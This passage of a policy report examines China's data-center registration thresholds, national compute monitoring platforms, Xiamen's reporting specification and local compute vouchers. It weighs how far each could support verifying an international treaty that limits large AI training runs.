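The table applies this to the two Chinese thresholds and to the lowest and highest cluster thresholds in the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. The last column shows how long the chips, running at 40 percent of peak speed, would take to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for a training run.

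| Threshold | Standard racks | H100s | Time for 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest treaty proposal | 8 | 16 | 5 years |
| Chinese registration | 100 | 190 | 5 months |
| Highest treaty proposal | 520 | 1,000 | 1 month |
| Shanghai energy inspection | 800 | 1,500 | 19 days |

China's registration threshold would be low enough for an agreement that covered clusters of about 1,000 H100s. The energy threshold would miss some of these clusters, but MIIT's handbook also recommends inspecting any data center that uses at least 10 million kilowatt-hours a year. That is an average of 1.1 megawatts, which fewer than 900 H100s would draw at full load.

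Neither cutoff would be low enough for the draft treaty. A server room with just under 100 racks could hold almost twelve times the treaty's 16-chip limit and complete a run of 10²² operations, the treaty's reporting threshold, in about a day and a half.

Small sites also matter if a developer can combine them. Scher and Thiergart warn that a state breaking an agreement would probably spread a training run over several data centers, and they give a 5,000-chip site as an example of one that could contribute. A site that size would fill about 2,600 standard racks, far above both Chinese thresholds. A company would need more than a hundred sites to house 20,000 H100s in unregistered sites alone. That would be slow and hard to hide, so the 100-rack threshold seems adequate for an agreement on very large training runs, provided companies comply with it.

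The conversion from racks to H100-equivalents will change as chip efficiency changes, because the Chinese thresholds measure power and the treaty thresholds measure computing capacity. If new chips did twice as much work per kilowatt, a site with 100 racks would hold about 380 H100-equivalents instead of 190. China would have to keep lowering its rack threshold as chips improved to cover the same amount of compute. If the chips were less efficient than the H100, the same site would hold fewer than 190 H100-equivalents, and China could raise the threshold.

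### What a declaration would still lack

The table below compares the fields in these documents with the contents of a declaration. The census notice only summarizes the form that companies filled in, so the form may have contained more.

| A declaration would need | What companies already report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Registered sites above 100 racks; addresses on the energy form; unfinished and planned sites in the census | Most smaller sites |
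| Owners | The company that runs the data center; the owner of capacity with an identifier | The owner of chips in rented racks |
| Chips | Number of chips and domestic share; proportion of GPU servers | Models and serial numbers |
| Interconnection | Nothing on the links between chips | Speed and layout of the links |
| Power | Monthly electricity use, meters and substations | Readings detailed enough to follow a single job |
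| Workloads | A general category, such as AI training | Size, dates and content of each large run |
| End users | Whether the operator rents out racks, sells compute or uses it | Names of customers |
| Changes | Periodic surveys | Updates every 90 days and notice before chips move |

Serial numbers should be the easiest missing information to report, since a company that can count its chips can usually list them too. Without serial numbers, inspectors could count the same 10,000 chips twice, in Shanghai one week and in Gansu the next. Reporting how the chips are connected would take more explanation, but engineers know how they wired their own clusters.

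Workloads and end users are harder to report, particularly for data centers that rent out racks. The customer brings the servers, and the operator supplies power, cooling and a network connection. The operator can report exactly how much electricity it uses, but may not know which model the customer is training or whether the customer has rented the servers to someone else.

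## What do the national monitoring platforms see, and could they show how chips are used?

A data center operator can measure how busy the chips are, even if it doesn't know what its customers are running. Chinese agencies have built several platforms that collect these readings automatically. News reports often confuse them because their names are similar. At least four are national, and many provinces, cities and telecom operators run their own.

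| Platform | Who runs it | Coverage | Data and frequency | Can it assign work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and scheduling test platform | Pengcheng Laboratory, as part of the National Data Administration's project | 1.45 million PFLOPS of AI capacity (August 2026) | Location, workload and utilization, in real time | On trial |
| China Computing Power Platform | A research institute under MIIT | All 31 provincial platforms; no published share of capacity | Facilities and their operation, automatically | Not yet nationwide |
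| National computing service platform | The national node of MIIT's interconnection system | Public capacity with an identifier | Registrations, orders and scheduling, in real time | Yes, for customers who ask |
| Supercomputing internet | A consortium of more than 200 members | More than 30 major centers (August 2025) | Core-hours supplied; frequency unpublished | Yes |
| Local platforms | Cities, provinces and companies | Varies | In Xiamen, daily reports with hourly readings | Varies |

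### The test platform in Shenzhen

Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen hosts the monitoring and scheduling test platform for the national network. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026) describes a screen there that shows computing resources across the country in real time. The data come from all ten clusters in the eight hubs and from some regions outside them. Deng Qing, a director at the laboratory, calls monitoring the "eyes" of the network and says the platform provides data on distribution, workload and utilization.

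At the end of March 2026, the platform covered 1.37 million of China's 1.88 million PFLOPS of intelligent compute (both at FP16), or about 72 percent, according to CGTN (2026). By late August it covered 1.45 million PFLOPS, according to 第一财经's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026).

But the country's total had grown to 2.185 million PFLOPS by the end of June, so the platform's share had fallen to at most about 66 percent. A People's Daily headline in September put it at "over 60 percent". The platform added 80,000 PFLOPS in five months, while the country added 305,000 in the first three of those months. The capacity outside the platform therefore grew from about 510,000 PFLOPS to at least 735,000, equivalent to about 740,000 H100s. Some of this capacity may be new equipment that operators haven't connected yet.

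The platform's scheduling, which means choosing the data center where a job will run, is less developed. More than 20 organizations that schedule computing jobs joined the platform in August, but the National Data Administration did not say how much capacity they can assign through it. The platform's official name still includes "test and verification". Deng describes monitoring as the prerequisite for scheduling, and China is building the two in that order.

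### MIIT's single ledger

The China Computing Power Platform, which also contains the register of facilities, is older. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, began developing it with industry partners in 2017. Its monitoring system is meant to give officials "one ledger" of the nation's computing resources, according to 环球网's *算得快更要用得好 全国一体化算力网建设提速* (2025).

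The first ten provincial-level regions connected their platforms in August 2025. They included Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang, where demand is high, and energy-rich Ningxia and Xinjiang. *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reported that the plan at the time was to connect all 31 regions by 2028. MIIT's order of January 2026, which also covered key companies, moved that deadline to the end of 2026. The order divided the work into two batches and called for a system of data quality checks, according to 环球网.

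In September 2026, at a conference in Langfang, MIIT announced that the platform had achieved integrated monitoring nationwide. He Baohong, CAICT's chief engineer, said all 31 provincial platforms had joined, and that it was now possible to determine the country's total compute and monitor how it was running. Xinhua's report doesn't give the number of data centers that send data or their share of national capacity, and it doesn't mention the key companies that the January order also covered. The announcement therefore shows that monitoring reaches every province, but not that it reaches every large data center. Two weeks earlier, the test platform in Shenzhen still lacked about a third of AI capacity.

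The platform has also stored billions of monitoring records, but the total doesn't show whether MIIT receives readings for chips or only for buildings. Three billion records could come from a million chips each reporting once an hour for about four months, or from a thousand buildings each reporting ten figures a minute for about seven months.

The platform also has a separate online marketplace. In September it had more than 10,000 registered companies, up from about 1,000 a year earlier, and more than 200 suppliers. Most of these companies are presumably customers, so the growth in registrations doesn't measure how many data centers MIIT monitors.

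Xinhua's longer report describes a new stage of "full-chain scheduling", but it also lists integrated scheduling among the next steps. For now the platform is mainly used for monitoring, although customers can order compute through its marketplace.

### Platforms that assign work

The national computing service platform is the center of MIIT's interconnection system, which issues the identifiers for shared capacity. MIIT explained in 中国电子报 in 2025 that interconnection means users can query public compute, communicate with it and use it.

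Under the construction plan for the system's nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* (2026), a customer can submit a request to a node once a supplier's capacity has an identifier. The node then searches for suitable chips and network routes. Cloud companies, telecom operators or the node's own operator distribute the task and make sure it runs. The system can therefore direct work to chips only when a customer has asked for them and a supplier has offered them.

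The nodes also collect data on suppliers, platforms, scheduling and applications, and report it to the national node. Local enterprises build the marketplace, while the local communications regulator builds the parts that manage identifiers and monitor operations in real time, so it doesn't have to wait for companies to report.

Orders for computing power could be useful evidence of how chips are used. CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026) describes the card-hour, one chip for one hour, as a standard unit for trading compute. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 70 million card-hours on H100s at 40 percent of peak speed. An order that size would be hard to overlook, even if the customer didn't explain what it was for. However, there would be no order to see if the developer trained on its own chips.

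The supercomputing internet has more experience of moving work between centers. By August 2025 it linked more than 30 major computing centers, according to 环球网. It supplied about 10 billion core-hours in 2024, equivalent to 1.1 million processor cores running all year. On average, each user drew on about three centers at once. The core-hours can't be converted into operations without knowing the type of core, because a core in an ordinary processor is far slower than an AI chip.

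Cao Zhennan, an engineer who works on the supercomputing internet, says linking the centers is difficult because their chips and servers differ. The bigger obstacle may be that the centers have different owners and business models. His team is connecting machines of the same design first and plans to deal with mixed designs later.

### What one city collects

Local platforms range from marketplaces to control rooms. In the Horinger cluster in Inner Mongolia, staff monitor and schedule capacity from several cloud providers. Wang and Wu report that China Mobile's branch in Hubei province combines its own data centers with other organizations' idle machines. Shanghai has two platforms, one for monitoring and scheduling and one for interconnection. Companies that supply compute to these platforms can receive policy or financial support, according to a notice from the city's data and communications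 authorities.

Xiamen, a port city in Fujian province, has made public the technical details of its reporting system. *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), the interface specification for the city's scheduling platform, lists every field that computing centers have to send. They report once a day on:

- each AI chip's brand, model, rated speed and ID, and the server that holds it
- each customer's name, organization code and industry
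- the capacity each customer leases, divided into Chinese and Nvidia chips
- each customer's use of GPUs, GPU memory, processors, storage and network bandwidth, for every hour of the day

The centers also send each customer's contract, with its value, its start and end dates and a code for the intended use.

This is far more detailed than a national total. An analyst could follow one customer's activity hour by hour and count the Nvidia chips that city customers lease. If every city used the same fields, the analyst could also use the organization code to identify a company renting chips in several places at once, unless it used subsidiaries with other codes.

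The specification still leaves gaps. The chip IDs in its examples look like database entries rather than manufacturers' serial numbers, so they might not help an inspector identify a physical chip. It has no fields for a data center's address, the layout of the links between chips or the electricity the servers draw. The data cover only "public" pools of capacity. Despite the platform's name, the specification covers only reporting and has no command for starting or moving a job, so any scheduling must happen through another channel.

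Xiamen's specification applies to only one city and doesn't mention passing the data to a national platform. It shows what Chinese data centers can report in practice, but not what officials in Beijing receive.

### What "connected" means

The word "connected" appears in most announcements about these platforms, with at least four meanings:

| What is connected | What the connection does |
|---|---|
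| A provincial platform | Exchanges data with the national platform |
| A data center under monitoring | Sends readings to a platform |
| A pool of capacity with an identifier | Accepts orders from customers |
| A center in the supercomputing internet | Accepts jobs from a shared scheduler |

The first two connections let officials observe. The other two let outsiders send work to the data center, within limits its owner has agreed to.

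CGTN reports that the national platform had "connected" 1.37 million PFLOPS, while Wang and Wu write that the monitoring system included the same capacity. The 72 percent is therefore the share of capacity that was monitored. It doesn't mean that an official in Beijing could assign a job to 72 percent of the country's AI chips or see what they were computing.

Nor does it mean that the chips have the fast links they would need to train one model together.

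Neither article explains how the platform counts a facility that is only partly connected. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs and rents out 2,000 of them. If it sends readings only for the rented chips, the platform might count 2,000 or all 10,000. This would matter a great deal for a compute declaration, because the company is most likely to train its own models on the other 8,000 chips.

### From utilization to operations

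If the platforms provide capacity and utilization, estimating the amount of computation is simple:

operations = capacity × utilization × time

Take a cluster of 10 EFLOPS, or about 10,000 H100s. That is less than half a percent of China's AI capacity in June 2026. If it runs at 40 percent utilization for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it performs:

10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

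This is about 30 times the draft treaty's limit for a training run. An agreement with a threshold of 10²⁶ would allow it, since the cluster would need more than nine months to reach that number.

Reported "utilization" may not show whether chips are running. In Xiamen's specification, a computing center's usage rate (使用率) is the share of its capacity that customers have leased. If a center has 100 PFLOPS and leases out 50, its usage rate is 50 percent, even if every chip is idle. For each customer's hourly figures, the specification uses a different word (利用率), which normally refers to activity, but doesn't define it.

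Leased chips can be idle for much of the time. Fang Lei, the chairman of a compute provider, told 中国证券报 that most customers other than foundation model developers rarely get above 20 percent GPU use in a single application. He compared them to people who rent a car for a month and drive it for two or three days. Fang has a commercial reason to stress the waste, because his company charges by the amount of computation instead of by time, but he is right that customers can lease chips without using them much.

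Even a measure of activity can mislead. Common monitoring software counts a GPU as busy whenever it is running any program. A chip can be counted as busy almost all the time and still do less than half the arithmetic it could, because it spends much of that time moving data or waiting for other chips.

Suppose customers lease half of a 100-PFLOPS center, their chips are busy 20 percent of the time, and a busy chip averages 40 percent of its peak speed. The three possible readings give very different estimates for 90 days:

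| What "utilization" measures | Reading | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capacity leased | 50% | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Share of time the chips are busy | 10% | 7.8 × 10²² |
| Share of peak arithmetic performed | 4% | 3.1 × 10²² |

Only the last is correct, and the first is more than twelve times too high. An agreement would have to specify the measure that states should report.

The less exact measures could still set a ceiling on the operations performed, equal to the chips' capacity multiplied by the time they were busy. If the 10-EFLOPS cluster was busy only 5 percent of the time over 90 days, it performed at most 4 × 10²⁴ operations at FP16. If the readings were genuine, monitors could then rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations there. They would also need to know the numerical precision, since work at FP8 (eight bits per number) would double the ceiling on many newer AI chips.

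### Telling training from other work

An accurate count of operations doesn't show what they were for. The 3 × 10²⁵ operations in the example could have been used for one large training run, hundreds of small ones, or answering users' questions.

When a trained model produces text, it performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token. A token is a word or piece of a word, and active parameters are the internal numbers the model uses to process it. A model with 50 billion active parameters therefore needs about 100 billion operations per token. With 3 × 10²⁵ operations, it could produce about 300 trillion tokens in 90 days, or 3.3 trillion a day, which is an ordinary volume for a large provider. China used more than 140 trillion tokens a day in March 2026, according to National Data Administration figures cited by CAICT.

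Changes in chip use over the day can help distinguish answering users from training a model. Many users are awake at the same hours, so demand for answers tends to rise in the day and fall at night. An invented customer in Xiamen's sample data uses 95 percent of its GPU capacity at ten in the morning and 45 percent at midnight. A large training run, by contrast, usually keeps thousands of chips busy day and night for weeks. Hourly records would show the difference, but a monthly average would hide it.

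The clue isn't conclusive, however. A company can run a finished model around the clock to process a large backlog of documents. Some training also looks like ordinary use, because in reinforcement learning the model writes many answers and learns from their scores.

Xiamen's contracts don't establish how the chips are used either. The specification has 13 codes for intended use, including transport, health care, finance and agriculture, but none for training a large model. A bank's contract would probably carry the finance code whether the bank was training a model or running one. The contract itself or its description field might be more informative, but both record the customer's plans rather than the chips' actual use.

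Four further kinds of evidence would help:

| Evidence | What it could show | Who has it in China |
|---|---|---|
| Job records | Which program ran on which chips, when and for whom | Data centers; schedulers, for jobs they assign |
| Network traffic | Whether many chips worked on one model | Data centers; Xiamen collects only the share of bandwidth in use |
| Power draw | Whether activity matches the declared work | Data centers; energy inspectors receive monthly totals |
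| Re-run samples | Whether the declared work gives the recorded result | No platform described here collects them |

Job records would be the most direct evidence of how chips are used. Operators of shared clusters normally use software that records who started each job, when it ran and which chips it used. A single job that ran on 10,000 chips for three months was very probably a training run. Xiamen's daily reports have no field for jobs. The supercomputing internet and the interconnection nodes should have records of the jobs they assign, but a customer who rents whole servers can start programs that don't appear in those records.

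Network traffic would show whether the chips were working together. Chips training the same model exchange large amounts of data at every step, in a regular rhythm. Chips used to answer users' questions usually work in much smaller groups. Xiamen's bandwidth figure is one percentage per customer per hour, which is too coarse to show the rhythm or which chips exchanged data.

Detailed power readings can reveal a similar rhythm, because a chip draws less power while it waits. The readings would need to be frequent, perhaps several a second, so the monthly totals that energy inspectors receive can't show this rhythm.

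Re-running samples tests the content of the work. A developer saves copies of its model at intervals during training. Verifiers choose a few intervals at random, repeat the training between one copy and the next with the declared code and data, and compare the results. They don't need to repeat much of it. If 5 percent of the intervals were false and verifiers tested 60, the probability of catching at least one would be:

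1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

This works only for jobs the developer has declared. To find undeclared jobs, Baker and colleagues combine it with the power accounting described earlier.

The current data may be enough for China's own purposes. An official who wants to fill empty data centers needs to know which ones have spare capacity, and whether they train models or answer questions matters less. The platforms lack much of the evidence on training because their designers built them for a different purpose.

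### Why another government would need its own instruments

Even perfect job records would have a basic weakness as evidence for a foreign government. A Chinese data center takes the readings, its operator transmits them, and a Chinese agency stores them. If any of the three changed the data, the US government might be unable to tell.

The quality checks in MIIT's January order can protect Beijing from careless or inflated reports by companies and local governments, but they can't protect the United States if Beijing decides to report something false.

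Xiamen's computing centers encrypt and digitally sign their reports. The signature lets the platform check which center sent a report and whether anyone altered it on the way, but neither the signature nor the encryption shows whether the reading was true when the center sent it.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a possible inspection system, assumes the worst case, in which a government and all its domestic companies cooperate to break an agreement. On that assumption, matching figures from a data center, a province and a ministry count as a single source. That may be too pessimistic for everyday violations, since a Chinese company could easily break an agreement without Beijing's knowledge, and the platforms might then help Beijing catch it. But an agreement between rivals also has to work if the government itself is cheating.

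The draft proposes network taps inside the data center, which would work as follows:

1. The taps copy the data that passes between the machines.
2. They calculate a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original, and send only the hash to the foreign verifier.
3. The data center keeps the original data.
4. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the data center must supply the data that match them.
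5. Computers in a sealed facility examine the data and release only an answer that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as whether the work was permitted.

The data center can't rewrite its records, because the new version wouldn't match the hashes. The data never leave the site, so the verifier doesn't learn trade secrets. In one respect this is less intrusive than Xiamen's platform, which receives customers' names and contracts.

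Separate processors from different supply chains would calculate each hash, and a mismatch would raise an alarm, so neither side would have to trust the other's chips. The draft's design should work with existing AI hardware and, in principle, with parts already on sale. The target cost is below 10 percent of that of the hardware under inspection, and ideally below 1 percent. The design also needs guards, cameras and regular inspections to stop anyone from running a cable around the tap.

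Power sensors would provide a second check, independent of the network. If the taps showed little activity while the servers drew nearly full power, inspectors would have a reason to look for a bypass. An American verifier would need its own experts to be able to inspect the sensor and follow the signal from the server to the reading.

None of this is ready for use between rivals. Baker and colleagues list open problems for both methods, including how to confirm from network data that a cluster ran only the declared work, and how to predict the power a job should draw. False alarms are another problem, because a mismatched hash could come from cheating, a software error or a stray particle that flipped a bit. The working draft warns that a country could dismiss real violations as malfunctions, but that treating every malfunction as a violation would soon destroy the agreement. The two sides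 would therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

The draft also argues that totals, such as the number of operations in a training run, aren't enough to stop secret AI development. It calls for evidence on every piece of work because the rules it considers are demanding and include bans on particular uses of a model. An agreement that covered only very large training runs could work with less evidence. It would limit something close to total operations, so accurate utilization data would be more useful.

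The Chinese platforms' hourly records could be more useful to outsiders if inspectors could check them against independent sensors. If a record showed a cluster running at 10 percent of capacity and the sensors showed 90 percent, inspectors would know to investigate that cluster. Before any sensors were installed, China could start giving the United States hashes of each day's platform records. The hashes would reveal nothing about Chinese companies and wouldn't prove that the records were true, but they would make it possible to detect whether anyone had later rewritten the records to fit a declaration.

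## What does the Chinese state use the network for at home?

The monitoring platforms can show officials where chips are idle, but officials can't simply order companies to rent them. Instead, local governments offer compute vouchers (算力券), which pay part of an approved user's bill for computing power. Voucher claims also give officials a record of what particular chips were doing, which the platforms mostly lack.

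### How a voucher works

Cities and provinces fund most computing vouchers from their industry and technology budgets. In July 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatization commission announced 600 million yuan in vouchers, which cover up to 30 percent of a user's cost of renting AI chips. Small, early-stage companies can have up to 100 percent covered for a year, with the city and their district splitting the cost. Shanghai also recommends users for a national voucher.

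Most governments pay only after the user has paid the provider. In the commission's 2026 voucher notice, a claim works as follows:

1. A company operating in Shanghai rents AI chips from an unaffiliated provider to develop or apply a large model or an AI agent.
2. It uses the chips and pays the bill. Storage, networking and security services don't count.
3. It files a claim in one of four rounds a year. Some providers file for their customers through the city's scheduling platform.
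4. An accounting firm compares the spending with contracts, invoices and bank records.
5. District officials check the claim and send their opinion to the city.
6. Reviewers pick entries from the company's list of computing jobs and look them up in the original log files.

If officials later find a violation, the company has to return the money.

The list of jobs is the part most relevant to an AI agreement. For each job, the company enters the type and number of chips, the task, the size of the model, the amount of data, and the start and end times to the second. Xiamen's daily reports don't include these job records.

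The form comes with an invented example. A company rents 128 Nvidia A800s for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, and uses 10,190 of those chip-days on five training jobs. At 40 percent of the A800's peak speed, the jobs would take about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, which is eleven times the draft treaty's reporting threshold and about a ninth of its limit.

Officials could also check whether the entries fit together. One of the five jobs trains a model with 9 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the job needs:

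6 × 9 billion × 25 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10²¹ operations

But the company used 56 chips for 27 days. At peak speed, they could have performed about 4 × 10²² operations in that time, and the job needed only 3 percent of that. In a real claim, such a gap might mean that the company had run the same data through the model many times, used the chips inefficiently or padded the bill.

Reviewers check whether the jobs listed in a subsidy claim really ran, because companies have a reason to exaggerate their computing use. These checks would be less useful for enforcing an agreement that limits training, since a company breaking the limit would want to hide its use and could do so by not claiming a voucher.

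Some work can't appear in these records. Beijing's industry bureau bars secret content from the contracts that users submit (*算力券政策申报说明*, 2026). The records also exclude work that companies run on their own chips, because vouchers only cover rent paid to unaffiliated providers.

### Hohhot's 50 million yuan

Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 50 million yuan a year for compute vouchers. Companies, universities and research institutes can use them to buy computing power through the Horinger cluster's monitoring and scheduling platform, according to China Daily's *Financial support to boost Hohhot's computing and AI industries* (2025). 廉 (2026) describes the vouchers as part of a 128-million-yuan annual fund, which also includes 20 million yuan for "model vouchers".

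Neither article gives the share of a bill that a Hohhot voucher covers. But the regional government has its own subsidy for purchases on the same platform, set out in *关于支持内蒙古和林格尔集群绿色算力产业发展的若干意见* (2024). Buyers who spend at least 1 million yuan a year get back 30 percent, up to 2 million yuan. Providers get a bonus of 10 percent of their sales on the platform, also up to 2 million yuan. For a provider with a single customer, the sums would be:

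| Annual purchase | Refund to the buyer | Bonus to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 million yuan | None | 0.05 million yuan |
| 2 million yuan | 0.6 million yuan | 0.2 million yuan |
| 5 million yuan | 1.5 million yuan | 0.5 million yuan |
| 10 million yuan | 2 million yuan (the cap) | 1 million yuan |

If Hohhot's vouchers followed the same rules, 50 million yuan would support up to 167 million yuan of purchases. The platform sold only 126 million yuan of computing power between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Xinhua's *呼和浩特绿色算力产业发展观察* (2026). Refunding 30 percent of that would have cost 38 million yuan, less than one year's budget. But the platform's manager expects sales of 300 million yuan in 2026. If all of those sales qualified, the refunds would cost 90 million yuan, and Hohhot would have to turn some buyers away or pay them less.

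Even if Hohhot spent its full voucher budget of 167 million yuan, the vouchers would leave records on only a small part of the city's compute. If a chip comparable to an H100 rents for 10 yuan an hour, the budget would keep about 1,900 of them running all year. The city has 125,000 PFLOPS of computing power, 96 percent of it for AI, which is equivalent to about 120,000 H100s if the city measures at FP16. The vouchers would therefore cover less than 2 percent of its AI capacity.

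Xiamen has a budget similar to Hohhot's but targets smaller users. The city's *关于加快推进智能算力发展和应用的通知* (2024) sets aside up to 50 million yuan a year to pay up to half the bill for companies that spend at least 50,000 yuan. That could cover 2,000 companies with the smallest eligible bill, whereas 25 large buyers at Inner Mongolia's cap could use up Hohhot's budget.

Local governments also subsidize different sides of the market. Inner Mongolia wants customers for its data centers, so it requires the chips to be in the Horinger cluster but lets the buyer be anywhere. Shanghai, which wants AI companies, subsidizes buyers that operate in the city, wherever the chips are.

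### Which users get the most

Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* describes the vouchers as help for small and medium-sized companies, which fits Xiamen better than Beijing. Under Beijing's 2025 terms, a company training a large model qualified only if its project had at least 80 million yuan in AI computing costs. Beijing's 2026 rules are open to smaller users but still favor particular kinds of work. Research institutes working on subjects such as robotics and AI for science can get back up to half their costs, while a company with a newly registered model can get back at most a tenth.

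Other governments divide the money in their own ways:

- Beijing E-Town, a development zone in the capital, pays up to 30 percent of the bill for training and applying models. Its *经开区2026年上半年“算力券”办事指南* (2026) provides for both an expert panel and an outside audit. With 100 million yuan a year and a cap of 20 million per user, five large users could take the whole budget.
- Shenzhen's "training vouchers" (训力券) cover up to 50 percent, or 60 percent for start-ups, with a cap of 10 million yuan. The user pays part of the bill with the voucher, and the provider then claims the money from the city. The city's *深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026) covers services completed since July 2024, so some providers may have waited well over a year.
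- Jiangxi province pays up to 20 percent, with a cap of 1 million yuan. Under *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法* (2026), users and providers both register on the provincial scheduling platform. If approved claims exceed the budget, the province lowers the percentage.
- Heilongjiang province issues vouchers in advance, so that companies don't have to pay the full bill first. They cover up to 30 percent, or 50 percent for approved research and priority industrial projects, with a cap of 4 million yuan a year.

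Heilongjiang's first voucher recipients included two large manufacturers, one of railway vehicles and one of power station boilers. Heilongjiang Daily's *龙江制造业智能化转型减负提速* (2026) reports that the railway company expects to save about 230,000 yuan. A software developer at the boiler company says the voucher has led it to prioritize some optional AI projects. If so, the subsidy is creating new demand as well as paying for computing the company would have bought anyway.

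Vouchers also give officials information about the users. The city of Beijing requires applicants to prove that they have registered their model with the authorities, describe the project and provide evidence of its purpose. For open-source projects, the city is testing a system in which developers publish their projects on approved platforms, including Alibaba's and Baidu's clouds, instead of applying. City officials choose the winners, and the platforms send the city details of the computing power those developers used.

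E-Town in Beijing is also making payment more automatic. It has opened a real-time subsidy platform for model vouchers and plans to speed up compute vouchers, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers*.

The state is also a customer. In its 2026 plan, Chongqing promises computing power for its digital governance centers and for training models that help run the city. Hanso gives two examples from elsewhere: a system that checks the cleanliness of street vendors selling rice noodles in Changsha, and the Qingyang government's use of DeepSeek in public services. He also mentions military operations, but only as a possible use of the network's computing power. His examples show that the state uses this compute, but not that it displaces other customers to get it.

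### Sites and electricity

Local governments influence where companies build data centers by offering them money and cheap power. In Inner Mongolia, new data centers with at least 3,000 standard racks, enough to hold about 5,800 H100s, should "in principle" go into the Horinger cluster. The published rule doesn't outright forbid building elsewhere, but a project that does so loses access to the policy's benefits, and officials also steer companies through informal guidance.

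Guangzhou's industry bureau (广州市工业和信息化局) proposes paying directly toward the construction of new AI data centers that are part of national, provincial or city plans. The subsidy would cover up to 30 percent of a company's investment, with a maximum of 50 million yuan. Companies could still build outside these plans, but they wouldn't receive the subsidy.

Electricity gives officials more leverage over data centers than subsidies do, because data centers cannot run without it. Inner Mongolia promises them cheap electricity, at least 80 percent of it green. Projects that cost at least 10 billion yuan and exceed 10,000 PFLOPS can also receive an allotment of renewable energy capacity once they are running.

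The region also penalizes energy waste. It plans to phase out data centers with an average annual power usage effectiveness (PUE) above 1.5 and requires new ones to stay below 1.2. Chongqing wants stricter energy reviews and more than 80 percent green power at new centers.

These rules concern energy, and none of them makes power conditional on what a company trains. In principle, a government could refuse to connect a data center whose owner hadn't declared a large training run, or cut its power if the owner broke a limit.

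### Pressure to use Chinese chips

The strictest reported rule on chips applies to state-funded data centers. Reuters reported in November 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the government had told new data centers receiving any state money to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along.

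Published local policies are milder. Shanghai pays up to 10 percent of the cost of AI computing facilities built on Chinese technology. Chongqing wants to explore a cluster of 10,000 cards that uses domestic chips, networks and training software. The city of Beijing gives no vouchers for equipment that national authorities have called a security risk or advised against using. Its rules don't name any products, so national authorities could extend the exclusion to more chips without the city rewriting its policy.

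Renting foreign chips may still qualify for support. The sample audit in Shanghai's 2026 notice lists Nvidia A100s and H100s beside Huawei's Ascend 910B, although American export controls bar Nvidia from selling the first two in China without a license. The example is invented, but the commission probably wouldn't have chosen those chips if its vouchers excluded them. A ban on foreign chips in state-funded buildings also doesn't necessarily prevent the state from subsidizing customers who rent them in private buildings.

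State-owned China Mobile has an AI center in Hohhot with roughly 20,000 AI cards, more than 89 percent of them Chinese, Xinhua reports. Together the cards provide 6.7 EFLOPS, an average of 335 trillion operations per second each. If that figure is at FP16, it takes about three of these cards to match one H100. Chinese chips protect the center from American export controls, but it needs more of them for the same work, which makes it harder to provide cheap computing power.

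### What the state has done and what it could do

Few of these policies are direct orders. The table separates reported actions, published rules, and steps the state could take but hasn't written into these policies.

| Lever | Reported action | Published rule | Possible further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouchers | Heilongjiang has issued its first batch | Higher rates for favored work; repayment after violations | Deny vouchers to developers that exceed a training limit |
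| Sites | Beijing chose the hubs | Inner Mongolia withholds benefits from large centers outside Horinger | Refuse any site to a particular developer |
| Electricity | Some centers have dedicated wind and solar power | Efficiency limits and energy reviews | Cut power to stop a training run |
| Chips | Reported removal of foreign chips from state-funded projects | Support for Chinese equipment; no vouchers for discouraged equipment | Ban foreign chips in private data centers |
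| Scheduling | Platforms place jobs for willing customers | Chongqing has a target for capacity available for scheduling | Take over private chips for state projects |

The reported chip order comes closest to direct control of private decisions, because it made companies change projects already under way. The vouchers give the state much less control, because a developer determined to do a forbidden training run could pay full price.

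### Three ways to read the policy

The simplest explanation is that the network is industrial policy. Data centers are expensive and earn nothing when idle. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology aims to reduce overcapacity in individual data centers, according to the translator's note in a translation of its 2025 notice by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. In its 2026 notice on interconnection nodes, the ministry also seeks more efficient use of public compute, 李 (2026) reports. The National Data Administration wants to cut costs for small and medium-sized companies, according to People's Daily.

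Local targets also fit this explanation. Chongqing aims to increase the number of companies using computing power from 2,000 in 2025 to 10,000 in 2027. This target encourages officials to hand out vouchers and gives them little reason to ask whether a customer is training too large a model.

One difficulty is that some companies, including Tencent, can't get enough chips, and subsidizing customers during a shortage may raise prices more than use. But data centers can sit idle during a shortage if they have the wrong chips or are hard for customers to use. Industrial policy would look like the better explanation if governments directed vouchers to underused data centers and cut the vouchers once those centers filled up.

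A second reading is that the network gives the state a way to direct companies and watch users. Beijing's favoring of certain projects, its requirement that models be registered, and the usage data from cloud platforms all support this reading. The reported order on foreign chips also supports it, because the order imposes costs on data centers to serve a national goal.

The voucher records are weaker evidence. Any government that refunds millions of yuan needs invoices and proof of use to prevent false claims. Companies also choose whether to apply, and the claims go to many separate city and provincial offices. The evidence would be stronger if officials used voucher records in an investigation unrelated to fraud, or if companies had to submit job logs for their own clusters without receiving a subsidy. An order to hand over private chips would be stronger still. The state doesn't yet seem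 to have settled on central control, since even the need for a unified scheduling authority is still an open question.

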